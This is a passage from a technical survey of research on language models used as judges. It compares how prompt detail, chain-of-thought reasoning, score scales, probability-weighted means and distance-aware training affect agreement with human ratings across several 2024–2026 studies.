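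Murugadoss and colleagues suspected that judges score text partly on how closely it resembles their training data, regardless of the prompt. They tested this with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, which requires no instructions. For qualities of the writing itself, such as fluency, perplexity correlated with human ratings at 0.51, compared with 0.44 for the models' prompted scores. So a judge's scores can match human ratings of fluency fairly well even if it makes little use of its instructions.

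### Three prompts for sentiment and toxicity

Vaugrante and Hagendorff ran a similar test on ten much newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. They measured both how far the models' scores were from human scores and how well the two agreed overall. Another model, Grok 4.1, wrote the sentences. Ten people rated each of the 501 sentiment sentences from 1 to 7, and fifteen rated each of the 521 toxicity sentences. The reference score for each sentence was the average of its human ratings.

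The shortest sentiment prompt gives the required output format after a single sentence of instructions, which labels 1 as very negative, 4 as neutral and 7 as very positive. The middle prompt for toxicity describes only the two ends of the scale and adds three scored examples (a harmless sentence, a stereotype and a hateful attack). The longest prompt describes every level and adds scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. All ten judges are reasoning models and can reason under any of these prompts, so the comparison is between amounts of instruction, not between CoT and direct scoring.

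Each row of the table averages 40 judges, one for every combination of ten models and four scales. The offsets are absolute values, so harsh and lenient judges do not cancel out.

| Prompt | Sentiment, MAE | Sentiment, offset | Toxicity, alpha | Toxicity, MAE | Toxicity, offset | Toxicity, offset without −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.910 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
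| Middle | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.916 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Longest | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.941 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

More detailed instructions made almost no difference to sentiment ratings, where Krippendorff's alpha between judges and people stayed between 0.963 and 0.964. The judges had little room to improve, since they missed by less than 0.4 points even with the shortest prompt. The human averages contain fractions, so a judge that always picked the nearest whole number from 1 to 7 would still typically miss by about a quarter of a point.

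Toxicity ratings had more room for improvement than sentiment ratings. The human raters agreed less about toxicity, with an alpha of 0.68 compared with 0.86 for sentiment. The judges' alphas are higher than these because each judge is compared with the average of all the raters, in which individual differences largely cancel out. On toxicity, the judges' alpha rose by 0.031 from the shortest prompt to the longest, and their MAE fell by about a quarter.

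### A repaired scale and a smaller error

Vaugrante and Hagendorff attribute most of the improvement in toxicity ratings to the scale from −3 to 3, whose 0 seems to have misled the judges. The published averages support this for the offset. They imply that it fell from about 0.42 with the shortest prompt to about 0.15 with the longest on that scale, but only from 0.14 to 0.11 on the other three, where the middle prompt did slightly better than the longest.

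The explanation works less well for the size of the errors on individual sentences. When two judges differed only in how detailed their prompts were, their MAEs differed by 0.12 points on average, or 0.10 if the −3 to 3 scale is left out. Most of this effect therefore has nothing to do with the meaning of 0. The longest prompt apparently helped judges tell mildly offensive sentences from seriously offensive ones on every scale.

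Most of that gain came from switching from the middle prompt to the longest, which lowered MAE from 0.64 to 0.50. Descriptions of the middle levels may be the reason. The human raters had seen a description of all seven levels, such as "noticeable negativity or mild stereotyping" for a 3, while the middle prompt described only 1 and 7. Describing only the ends was enough on BiGGen Bench, but that study measured only correlation.

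The examples could also be responsible, though. The researchers took them from sentences that the same group of people had rated, and preferred those on which the raters agreed. A judge with many such examples can learn how harshly these people rate without using the written rules. The longest prompt changes the rules, the examples and the reasoning procedure together, so either explanation could be right.

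No prompt removed the models' own tendencies. Qwen 3.8 27B had the largest average offset for toxicity, 0.23 points, and leaving out the −3 to 3 scale did not change it. Averaging the scores of three models with the same prompt and scale reduced the average offset by 18.6 percent for toxicity and 27.9 percent for sentiment. For sentiment, this reduction was larger than with any level of detail in the prompt, although the offset was tiny to begin with.

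Even the shortest prompt did better than two widely used toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective, whose MAEs were 1.31 and 0.97. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because they estimate the probability that a text is toxic rather than how toxic it is, and the researchers simply rescaled those probabilities to the range from 1 to 7.

### Stricter instructions and lower reasoning effort

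The same study includes a task with only two possible verdicts. Judges received a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, along with the correct answer and Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer, and had to decide whether Gemini's answer was correct. Accuracy was 96.6 percent with the shortest prompt and 96.0 percent with the longest, but the mistakes differed. Out of about 12,000 verdicts per prompt, wrong acceptances fell from about 330 with the shortest prompt to 249 with the longest, while wrong rejections rose from about 76 to 226.

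The wording of the longest prompt probably explains this. It instructs the judge to check the reasoning behind an answer and to reject the whole response for one critical error, even if the final answer looks plausible. A judge that follows this instruction will reject some correct answers that Gemini reached through faulty reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 98.1 to 93.7 percent, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 97.4 to 93.5. These two models may have followed the instruction most closely. The reference verdicts are also not fully independent of the judges, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the judges' majority verdict wherever at least 90 percent of the judges agreed.

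On this task they also varied reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Lowering it from medium to low barely changed accuracy (96.5 and 96.4 percent) or leniency, the share of errors in which a judge accepts a wrong answer (69.2 and 66.9 percent). Only 2 percent of verdicts switched.

The researchers did not vary effort for sentiment or toxicity, so their results do not show that effort makes no difference to ratings. In the two-verdict task, the judge is given the correct answer and mostly has to check whether two answers match. All 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 items, so most items were too easy for extra reasoning to help.

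### Detail, reasoning and scale in dialogue ratings

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) added detailed scoring instructions and CoT in separate steps. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4, on Topical-Chat. Test designers use item response theory, a family of statistical models, to separate an exam question's difficulty from a student's ability. Here it separates a judge's strictness from a text's quality.

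The version for ordered scores is called the graded response model. Each text has an unobserved quality θ, and the probability that a judge gives it a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

The threshold bₖ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring k or higher, and the parameter a measures how sharply the judge distinguishes texts on either side of that threshold.

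Suppose a judge uses three levels, with a = 2, b₂ = −1 and b₃ = 1. A slightly better than average text, with θ = 0.5, has a 95 percent chance of scoring at least 2 and a 27 percent chance of scoring 3, so it has a 5 percent chance of scoring 1 and a 68 percent chance of scoring 2. If a stricter judge, with both thresholds one unit higher, rates the same text, θ is unchanged, but the chance of a 3 drops to 5 percent and the chance of a 1 rises to 27 percent.

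To fit the model, Choi and colleagues ran each judge with the original prompt and three trivially altered versions, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. To measure prompt consistency, they calculated how much θ varied among texts that had received the same score, and compared the results across the four prompts. C_V is the standard deviation of the four results divided by their mean, and a value below 0.1 counts as stable. They also calculated marginal reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much of the variation in θ reflects real differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

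Longer definitions made judges less sensitive to these small changes. The detailed prompt for engagingness, for example, adds that dull, generic replies should score low and informative ones high. Averaged over five qualities, C_V fell from 0.21 to 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.23 to 0.15 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.29 to 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick.

Adding CoT to the detailed prompt did not bring further improvement overall in Choi and colleagues' figures, although they report that it did. C_V improved in 12 of the 35 combinations of judge and quality, worsened in 22 and stayed the same in one. Its average rose from 0.16 to 0.17. Llama 4 Maverick became much steadier, with C_V falling from 0.16 to 0.06, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 0.15 to 0.33.

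Reasoning also had mixed effects on marginal reliability. The average over the seven judges rose from 0.46 to 0.59 for understandability but fell from 0.71 to 0.63 for groundedness. The printed CoT prompt has a scale of 1 to 5 for three of the qualities, while the output format of the other prompts has 1 to 3. This may be a misprint, because the judges' reliability under CoT was close to what it was with three levels and well below what it was with five.

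Changing the number of levels on the scale had the clearest effect. For naturalness, coherence and engagingness, reliability was between 0.57 and 0.87 with three levels and at least 0.90 with five. Using seven levels did not consistently improve it further. Some of the improvement from three to five levels is almost automatic, because a finer scale shows more precisely where the judge places a text.

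Choi and colleagues compared the judges with human raters only under the original prompts, so it is unknown how detail, CoT and scale affect agreement with people. A judge can also be highly reliable in their sense without agreeing closely with people. When the same models rated generated images, their reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but the correlation of their scores with human ratings ranged from −0.25 to 0.22.

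Their measure of distance from people would not have settled the matter anyway. It is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the judge's θ values would have to move to match the distribution of the human ones. It ignores which text has which value, so a judge that swapped the best and worst replies could still appear close to people. It should also miss most of a constant offset, because the fitted thresholds absorb a judge's harshness, as in the example of the stricter judge. On Topical-Chat, groundedness had the largest distances of the five qualities (0.54 to 0.57), although its correlations with human ratings were mostly higher than those for the other four.

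### Human rights principles on a nine-point scale

In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) compared minimal and more detailed instructions for language models that judge replies without writing out their reasoning. They asked four chatbots 1,124 questions designed to test respect for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as whether a state should allow a prisoner on death row to volunteer for medical experiments. Two experts divided the replies between them and labelled each as aligned with the declaration, partially aligned or misaligned. Four models then judged the replies: GPT-4o mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Fanar, a Qatari model. Each judge returned a label (aligned or misaligned) and a rating from 1 (fully aligned) to 9 (fully misaligned).

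The minimal prompt told the judge to act as an expert on the declaration. The detailed prompt added principles such as dignity and non-discrimination, and a third version added four scored examples. Excluding partially aligned replies, the judges made two kinds of error. A missed violation is a reply that the experts called misaligned and the judge called aligned, and a false alarm is the reverse.

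| Judge | Missed, minimal | Missed, detailed | Missed, with examples | False alarms, minimal | False alarms, detailed | False alarms, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 115 | 112 | 129 | 268 | 252 | 215 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 272 | 229 | 258 | 134 | 153 | 135 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 189 | 198 | 206 | 224 | 195 | 145 |
| Fanar | 278 | 318 | 224 | 19 | 16 | 48 |

For the first three judges, which rated about 3,356 replies each, mentioning the principles removed only about one error in twenty. Raad and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned the declaration. This is plausible because the text is famous and even the minimal prompt names it. Similarly, naming a quality gave judges most of what they needed in 2024. BiGGen Bench's item-by-item criteria, which a model could not have learned in advance, helped GPT-4o far more.

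Fanar did worse with the principles than without them and better with the examples. Its safety filter blocked about a third of the replies, and the number varied by prompt, so its three columns do not cover exactly the same set.

The examples mostly changed how strict the judges were. With examples, GPT-4o mini, Grok and Gemini raised fewer false alarms but missed more violations than with the detailed prompt, while Fanar did the opposite. The same shift appeared in the 711 partially aligned replies that Raad and colleagues analysed separately. With the detailed prompt, GPT-4o mini labelled 62.3 percent of these replies misaligned, while Fanar labelled 90.8 percent of them aligned. The examples brought these two judges closer together, but the order of the four judges from strictest to most lenient stayed the same.

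These results concern only the two labels. The experts did not rate the replies from 1 to 9, so the study cannot show how far the judges' ratings were from human ones. With the detailed prompt, Grok and Gemini's ratings clustered at 1 and Fanar's at 3, while GPT-4o mini used more of the range. Clustering at 1 is not necessarily an error, because the experts had called two-thirds of these replies aligned. The four examples, whose ratings covered the scale, led the judges to spread their ratings more widely. Raad and colleagues call this better calibrated, but without human ratings of severity, we cannot tell whether the wider spread is closer to people's views or further from them.

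## How written reasoning narrows the range of scores a judge considers

Most users read only a judge's score, not the judgement distribution, which is the set of probabilities the judge assigns to the possible scores. On a scale from 1 to 9, a score of 7 can mean that the judge assigned nearly all the probability to 7, or only a little more to 7 than to 8.

One can turn the distribution into a single score by taking either the most likely score or, as G-Eval does, the probability-weighted mean. Suppose a judge gives text A a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives text B a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 7 for both, so the texts tie, but the means are 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B, which puts A ahead.

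If the judge has to write an explanation first and is then almost certain of a 7 for both texts, both means are about 7.0 and the difference between the texts is lost. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that CoT narrows the distribution and that judges often choose between texts less accurately as a result.

### The best score depends on the measure

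Suppose a judge on a 1-to-5 scale assigns probability 0.4 to a score of 1, 0.3 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, and that the human score follows the same probabilities. To match the human score exactly as often as possible, the judge should answer 1. To minimize the average distance from the human score, it should answer 4, the median. To minimize the average squared distance, it should answer 3.1, the mean. Taking the most likely score therefore suits exact agreement but can do badly on measures that take distance into account.

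The mean can reach 1 or 5 only when the judge is certain, so it pulls uncertain scores towards the middle of the scale. It breaks ties, which helps rank correlation, but it can also narrow the spread of scores across texts, which can lower QWK.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tried both methods with six small judge models on summaries, dialogue, chatbot replies and other texts that people had rated. The mean usually had the higher rank correlation with the human ratings. Each of the five rating scales they tried, from 1–3 to 1–100, performed best for at least one combination of judge and dataset.

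### One explanation out of many

A judge can often explain a score in several ways. For the same essay, it might write about the clear structure in one run and the weak ending in the next, and these explanations may lead to different scores. Write S for the score and R for the explanation the judge happens to write. The law of total variance splits the variance of the score into two parts:

Var(S) = E[Var(S | R)] + Var(E[S | R])

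The total variance in a judge's scores has two parts. The first is the variance that remains after the judge has written an explanation, averaged over all the explanations it might write. The second is the variance in the average score from one explanation to another.

Suppose the judge writes a favourable explanation half the time and a critical one the other half. After the favourable one, it gives an 8 with probability 0.9 and a 7 with probability 0.1, for a mean of 7.9. After the critical one, it gives a 6 with probability 0.9 and a 7 with probability 0.1, for a mean of 6.1. The variance after either explanation is 0.09. The two means are each 0.9 away from their average of 7, so the variance between explanations is 0.81 and the total variance is 0.90. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.95 points across both explanations, but 0.3 points after either one.

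A single written explanation removes the second part from the distribution. Another run could still produce the other explanation and a 6, but one run doesn't show that uncertainty. Repeating the run doesn't show it either if the judge always writes its most probable explanation, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

The formula alone does not prove that CoT gives a narrower distribution than direct scoring. A judge that scores directly does not work through every possible explanation and average the results, so its distribution need not have the total variance. One could test the account by sampling many explanations for each text and averaging the score distributions that follow them. If the account is right, the average should be about as wide as the direct distribution. Wang and colleagues did not run this test. Yamauchi and colleagues saw a gain from averaging five reasoned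 scores, which suggests that different explanations lead to usefully different scores.

A judge can become more certain after writing an explanation without becoming more accurate. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that as models reasoned through questions about images, the probability of their final answer rose at almost the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. The probability also rose with the number of times the answer had already appeared in the reasoning. Similarly, a judge that has just written "a strong reply with small flaws" is likely to be confident of a 7 or an 8, even if the flaws are serious.

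Narrowing often helps in arithmetic, because there is one right answer and any probability on the others is a chance of getting it wrong. With ratings, however, the probability on neighbouring scores can carry information. In the example of texts A and B, the 0.4 probability on a score of 8 is the only sign that A is better.

### What narrowing costs

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, which was trained as a judge. The judges scored chatbot replies from 1 to 9 for general quality, including factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for a short explanation before the score. The replies came in pairs from RewardBench and MT-Bench, and a judge was right about a pair if it gave the higher score to the reply that people preferred. A tie counted as half right.

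The researchers converted the scale to run from 0 to 1 and measured the width of each distribution by its standard deviation. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average standard deviation was 0.103 with direct scoring and 0.039 with CoT, or about 0.8 and 0.3 points on the original scale. For Llama, the average fell from 0.101 to 0.060. CoT narrowed the distribution in all twelve comparisons, which covered these two judges, both benchmarks and three ways of judging.

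The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs that each judge got right when it scored one reply at a time.

| Judge | Most likely score, CoT | Most likely score, direct | Mean, CoT | Mean, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

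Removing CoT raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points when the researchers used the most likely score, and by 6.5 points when they used the mean of the score distribution. If the explanations had only led the judges to worse conclusions, the two gains should have been similar. The difference suggests that CoT lowered accuracy mostly by changing the probabilities of the less likely scores, which only the mean uses.

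Wang and colleagues also had the judges score both replies in one prompt. Using the mean, direct scoring was more accurate than CoT in 30 of 40 comparisons across both formats, all four judges, MT-Bench and the four parts of RewardBench. CoT was more accurate in 9, and one was a tie.

Mathematics and code make up the largest part of RewardBench. When judges scored one reply at a time and the researchers took the mean, all four judges were more accurate on this part without CoT. Llama's accuracy was 70.2 percent with CoT and 81.9 percent without. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the benefits of CoT for solving mathematics problems, because writing a short comment on a solution is very different from working the problem out.

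The results for tied pairs show the lost information more directly. Ties were less common with CoT. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both replies in 17 percent of pairs with direct scoring and 13 percent with CoT. For Llama, the figures were 35 and 27 percent. But the mean broke ties more accurately with direct scoring. On GPT-4o's tied pairs, it was right 72 percent of the time with direct scoring and 64 percent with CoT, where guessing would be right half the time. For Llama, the figures were 69 and 60 percent. On MT-Bench, however, GPT-4o's figure was 62 percent with both methods.

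The amount of narrowing alone does not predict how much CoT will reduce a judge's accuracy. CoT narrowed GPT-4o's distribution by 62 percent on RewardBench but lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 points. It narrowed Llama's by 41 percent and lowered its accuracy by 6.6 points. Perhaps GPT-4o's explanations were good enough to make up for the information lost, or its less likely scores held less information to begin with.

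Some of the small models' losses may also have a technical cause. For direct scoring, the researchers made these models begin their replies with the score label, so that a score had to come next. With CoT, the models had to finish an explanation and then give a score in a form the program could find. When the program found no score, it recorded a 1, the lowest score, so any unreadable reply counted against CoT as a very harsh judgement.

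### Where CoT helped

CoT mostly improved accuracy in pairwise ranking, where the judge reads two replies and picks the better one without scoring either. When the researchers used the mean, CoT was more accurate in seven of the eight combinations of judge and benchmark. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 74.2 percent with CoT and 68.6 percent without. On MT-Bench, Prometheus was right 75.4 percent of the time with CoT and 33.4 percent without, which is much worse than guessing. The exception was GPT-4o on RewardBench, where accuracy was 88.6 percent with CoT and 90.5 percent without.

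Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts is harder than scoring one, so small models gain more from reasoning than they lose from the narrower distribution. When the judge scored both replies in one prompt, small models no longer needed CoT, and Prometheus reached 80.9 percent on MT-Bench without it. Scoring may serve as an intermediate step, since the judge has to assess both replies before the program compares them.

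For GPT-4o, most differences were small, and some favoured CoT. When it scored one reply at a time on MT-Bench, it was right 83.6 percent of the time with CoT and 83.2 percent without, not a significant difference. On a scale from 1 to 99, CoT was more accurate on both benchmarks, with 87.4 percent against 86.7 on RewardBench and 84.8 against 82.9 on MT-Bench. This may be partly because OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens. On the 1 to 99 scale, these covered over 99 percent of the probability with CoT but only about 90 percent with direct scoring, so the means from direct scoring left out some of the distribution.

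The results give users of small judges a good reason to score directly and take the mean, but users of GPT-4o have much less reason to avoid CoT. The researchers tried only one CoT prompt for each way of judging, and each asked for only a brief explanation. They did not test a judge that writes its own reference answer first.

### Preferences instead of ratings

In all of these comparisons, humans only chose between two replies, and no one checked the judges' scores against human ratings. Like rank correlation, the accuracy figures do not measure whether scores are too high or too low. They show that CoT can make a judge worse at telling which text is better, but not whether it increases MAE or lowers QWK.

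An appendix to the study uses ordinal ratings, but only with direct scoring. The researchers took 1,000 chatbot replies from HelpSteer2, in which several people rated each reply from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and measured how far the judge's distribution was from the distribution of human ratings. With the scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the Wasserstein distance for GPT-4o's helpfulness ratings was 0.188 using the whole distribution, 0.218 using only the most likely score and 0.221 using only the mean. The whole distribution was closest for all five qualities and for both GPT-4o and Llama. This is partly to be expected, because a single number cannot match a set of ratings that differ. The mean had no clear advantage over the most likely score in this test, although it had been much better at picking the preferred reply.

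*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) provides some evidence about ordinal ratings, although the study had another purpose. It used the open-weight model OLMo 2 32B to rate texts from 0 to 2. An earlier study had asked its judge for an explanation and then a score. With OLMo, asking for the score first gave better agreement with human annotators and reduced the output from about 150 tokens per text to 10. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, though a three-level scale leaves little room for a distribution to narrow.

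### Scores that heap on a few values

A judge can be unsure about every text and still give most of them the same few scores. Survey researchers call this clustering of scores heaping. It concerns the scores of many texts, whereas the narrowing that Wang and colleagues measured concerns the probabilities of the possible scores for one text. Narrowing can also occur without heaping, since a judge that is certain about every text may still use the whole scale.

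*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) found heaping in five open-weight models that scored political texts from 1 to 9. The models rated fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements and grandstanding in US congressional hearings. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements a 1 or an 8. The models wrote no reasoning before scoring, so CoT cannot have caused the heaping.

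Licht and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour certain numbers from their training. In one large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent". A judge's probability distribution over scores can also favour round numbers. When GPT-4o used CoT to score MT-Bench replies from 1 to 99, Wang and colleagues found that it assigned an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of 5 and 0.002 to each number adjacent to a multiple of 5.

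Taking the mean can spread the scores out again, but only if the judge is unsure. Licht and colleagues found that it helped in most cases but barely changed the scores of Llama 3.3 70B, which put nearly all its probability on one score. The researchers left CoT out of their experiments because of Wang and colleagues' findings. If CoT makes a judge more certain, it should make the mean less useful against heaping, though these studies didn't test that directly.

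Heaping distorted the distances between scores much more than their order. To produce the reference scores, people compared the texts in pairs, and a statistical model placed each text on a continuous scale according to which comparisons it had won. After seeing five scored examples, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B ordered the advertisements almost equally well, with Spearman correlations of 0.90 and 0.92. But Llama's root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared distance between a model's scores and the reference scores, was 0.25, while Qwen's was 0.17.

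The examples sometimes improved the order of a model's ratings but moved them further from the reference scores. When Llama 3.1 8B rated grandstanding, the examples raised its correlation from 0.57 to 0.61 but also raised its RMSE from 0.16 to 0.39. Similarly, CoT improved the order of DeepSeek's essay scores but lowered their QWK.

A longer scale helps, but not in proportion to its number of levels. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 chatbot replies in several formats. The judges used the 0-to-100 scale so unevenly that it was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. That is two to three times the equivalent number for the 1-to-5 scale, although the 0-to-100 scale has about twenty times as many levels.

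Gondara and colleagues also found that the choice of rank correlation can hide ties. Of the formats they compared, a simple two-way verdict came out best on tau-b, which adjusts for ties, but worst on plain tau and on agreement about the best reply. The two-way verdict left several replies tied for first on more than three-quarters of the prompts. A comparison between CoT and direct scoring could be misleading for the same reason if one produces more ties and the researchers report only tau-b.

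Written reasoning does not prevent heaping, the clustering of scores on a few values. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score essays from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half-point steps. The model's written justifications were coherent legal analyses, yet it gave each of the 15 essays the study examined most closely either a 3.5 or a 7.5. In a larger set of 150 scores, it also gave a few 1.5s and 5.5s. Someone who read only the justifications would have had no reason to suspect that the model used so few of the available scores.

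### Training that takes distance into account

One remedy for narrowing is to leave out the reasoning. Another, which Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) used in *TRACT*, is to keep the reasoning and train the judge so that the distribution after it gives better scores.

Language models usually learn from cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct token. Suppose the correct score is 5. One judge assigns 0.6 to a 5 and 0.4 to a 4, while another assigns 0.6 to a 5 and 0.4 to a 1. Cross-entropy is the same for both, −ln 0.6 or about 0.51, although the second judge's wrong score is much further from 5. Their mean scores are 4.6 and 3.4, which give squared errors of 0.16 and 2.56.

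TRACT adds this squared error to the loss. Write x for the prompt with the text, r for the reasoning, y for the correct score and p for the model's probabilities. The judge's score is its mean after the reasoning,

ŷ = Σₖ k · p(k | x, r)

and the loss is

λ(ŷ − y)² − log p(r, y | x)

where λ, usually 1, sets the weight of the squared error. The second term is the cross-entropy for the reasoning and the score. Both terms are useful. The squared error alone would be zero for a judge that put half its probability on 1 and half on 5 when the correct score was 3, but the second term penalises that judge heavily because it gave no probability to a 3.

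Training has two stages. In the first, Mistral 7B learns from about 100,000 examples with reasoning and scores generated by GPT-4. In the second, this trained model writes its own reasoning and scores for the same texts. The researchers discard its scores, pair its reasoning with the original scores, and train a fresh copy of Mistral 7B on these pairs.

The second stage is necessary because, in use, the judge must score texts from its own reasoning, not GPT-4's. After the first stage, the model's RMSE on the training texts was 0.12 when it read GPT-4's reasoning but 0.63 when it read its own. It had learned to get the score from explanations it could not write itself. After the second stage, the RMSE was 0.45 whether the model read the reasoning it had trained on or new reasoning of its own.

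Chiang and colleagues tested the judges on four sets of chatbot replies scored from 1 to 5. The table shows the average Pearson correlation between the judges' scores and the reference scores.

| Training and score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, single score | 0.488 | 0.557 |
| Squared error included, mean score | 0.623 | 0.650 (TRACT) |

The new loss, which takes the distance between scores into account, improved the correlation more than reasoning did. It raised the correlation by 0.135 without reasoning and by 0.093 with it. Reasoning added 0.069 with ordinary training and 0.027 with the new loss, and most of that 0.027 came from one test set, MT-Bench, where the correlation rose from 0.483 to 0.555. When the judge had learned to reason only from GPT-4, in the first stage of training, its correlation was 0.556, lower than the 0.623 it reached without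 reasoning.

A judge's score distribution can still be useful after reasoning. Chiang and colleagues trained a judge on self-written reasoning with cross-entropy only. Its correlation was 0.521 when they used the single score it wrote and 0.617 when they used the mean of its score distribution, so reasoning had not removed all the information in the less likely scores.

TRACT trains equally on all of the model's own reasoning, even reasoning that leads to a poor score. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead. The model writes sixteen chains of reasoning for each text, and training makes a chain more likely if the mean score that follows it is close to the correct one. With Mistral, the average Pearson correlation rose from 0.632 for TRACT to 0.679, and MAE fell from 0.813 to 0.697 points. With Qwen3 8B, a newer model, the correlation rose from 0.631 to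 0.670.

The reward had to depend on the judge's whole distribution over scores. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded the Mistral judge only for writing exactly the right score, the correlation was 0.641. When they based the reward on the squared error of the most likely score, it was 0.634, hardly better than TRACT. Most lines of reasoning already led to the right score, so these rewards could not distinguish reasoning that left the judge 90 percent sure of a 5 from reasoning that left it 80 percent sure.

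After this training, averaging the means from ten explanations raised the correlation only from 0.679 to 0.681. Chiang and colleagues also found little gain from averaging up to five explanations from TRACT, although averaging did improve their ordinary CoT judge. Part of the reason is that a mean is already a fraction, so there are few ties left for averaging to break. The trained judges may also reach nearly the same score through different explanations.

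These training results are weaker evidence of agreement with people than the correlations suggest. GPT-4 assigned all the scores in the training set and in one of the four test sets, and Zhang and colleagues report that the reference scores in the other three come from people or GPT-4. A judge can therefore do well partly by learning to score as GPT-4 does, including any tendency to be harsher or more lenient than people. The same loss would work with human scores, but training would require enough of them, and users would need access to the judge's probabilities, which many commercial models provide only in part or not at all.

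## Reasoning models as judges, and judges that write nothing

TRACT and REAL trained small judges to reason about ratings, but many judges in use today are general reasoning models that learned to reason mainly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. These models often reason before scoring even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so a direct prompt may no longer provide a no-reasoning baseline for a CoT prompt.

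### Prompted and trained reasoning

A CoT prompt changes what the model reads but not its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Training for reasoning does change the parameters, using reinforcement learning to reward attempts at a problem that reach the right answer. Over many problems, the model learns to work in long chains of steps and to check and correct them. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from an ordinary model, V3, largely in this way.

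This training rewards right answers rather than agreement with a group of human raters, so it doesn't necessarily produce a better judge. It also complicates experiments, because if R1 and V3 rate an essay differently, the cause could be R1's written reasoning or anything else the extra training changed. Models with a thinking mode that users can switch on and off, such as the Qwen 3 family, allow a cleaner comparison because the parameters stay the same. Other models only let users choose how much they reason.

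### Reasoning that nobody asked for

Asking a model for only the answer does not reliably stop it from reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut it off after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning. They tested 29 open-weight models on mathematics, logic and language questions.

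On the two mathematics benchmarks, 43 percent of the requested answers were longer than 16 tokens, and most of these long answers contained a real reasoning step. Even when the researchers forbade any working "under any circumstances", the models still gave long answers a third of the time. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, long requested answers were right 38.0 percent of the time, while forced answers to the same questions were right 17.7 percent of the time.

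Unasked reasoning therefore hides part of what CoT does. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, gained 2.7 points from CoT on MATH-500 when the researchers compared it with requested answers and 16.0 points when they compared it with forced ones, although its reasoning mode was off throughout. If w is the share of requested answers that are long, then roughly

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

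For Qwen4-Max, w was 0.79, and 0.21 × 16.0 gives 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 observed. The formula worked less well on other benchmarks and failed on HotpotQA, where many answers were long only because they were long names.

None of these tasks is a rating task, and nobody seems to have measured w for judges. If judges also reason unasked, comparing CoT with a direct prompt would understate both the harm and the benefit of reasoning. For example, if CoT lowers a judge's accuracy by 10 points but the judge already reasons on half the texts under the direct prompt, the comparison would show a loss of only about 5 points.

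Ariel and colleagues checked 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to prevent written reasoning in the direct answer. Among the rating experiments, Bavaresco and colleagues came close to preventing it by limiting direct answers to 25 tokens, as did Wang and colleagues by beginning their small judges' replies with the score label. Xiong and colleagues used a reasoning model that could also reason under the plain prompt, so the loss they found with CoT may be an underestimate. The problem is getting harder to avoid. Ariel and colleagues report that users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers.

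### Judges that return only probabilities

A judge can also be a classifier that cannot write text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two of these, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Each takes a text, a criterion and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer. In the main comparison, the most probable answer counts as the classifier's rating.

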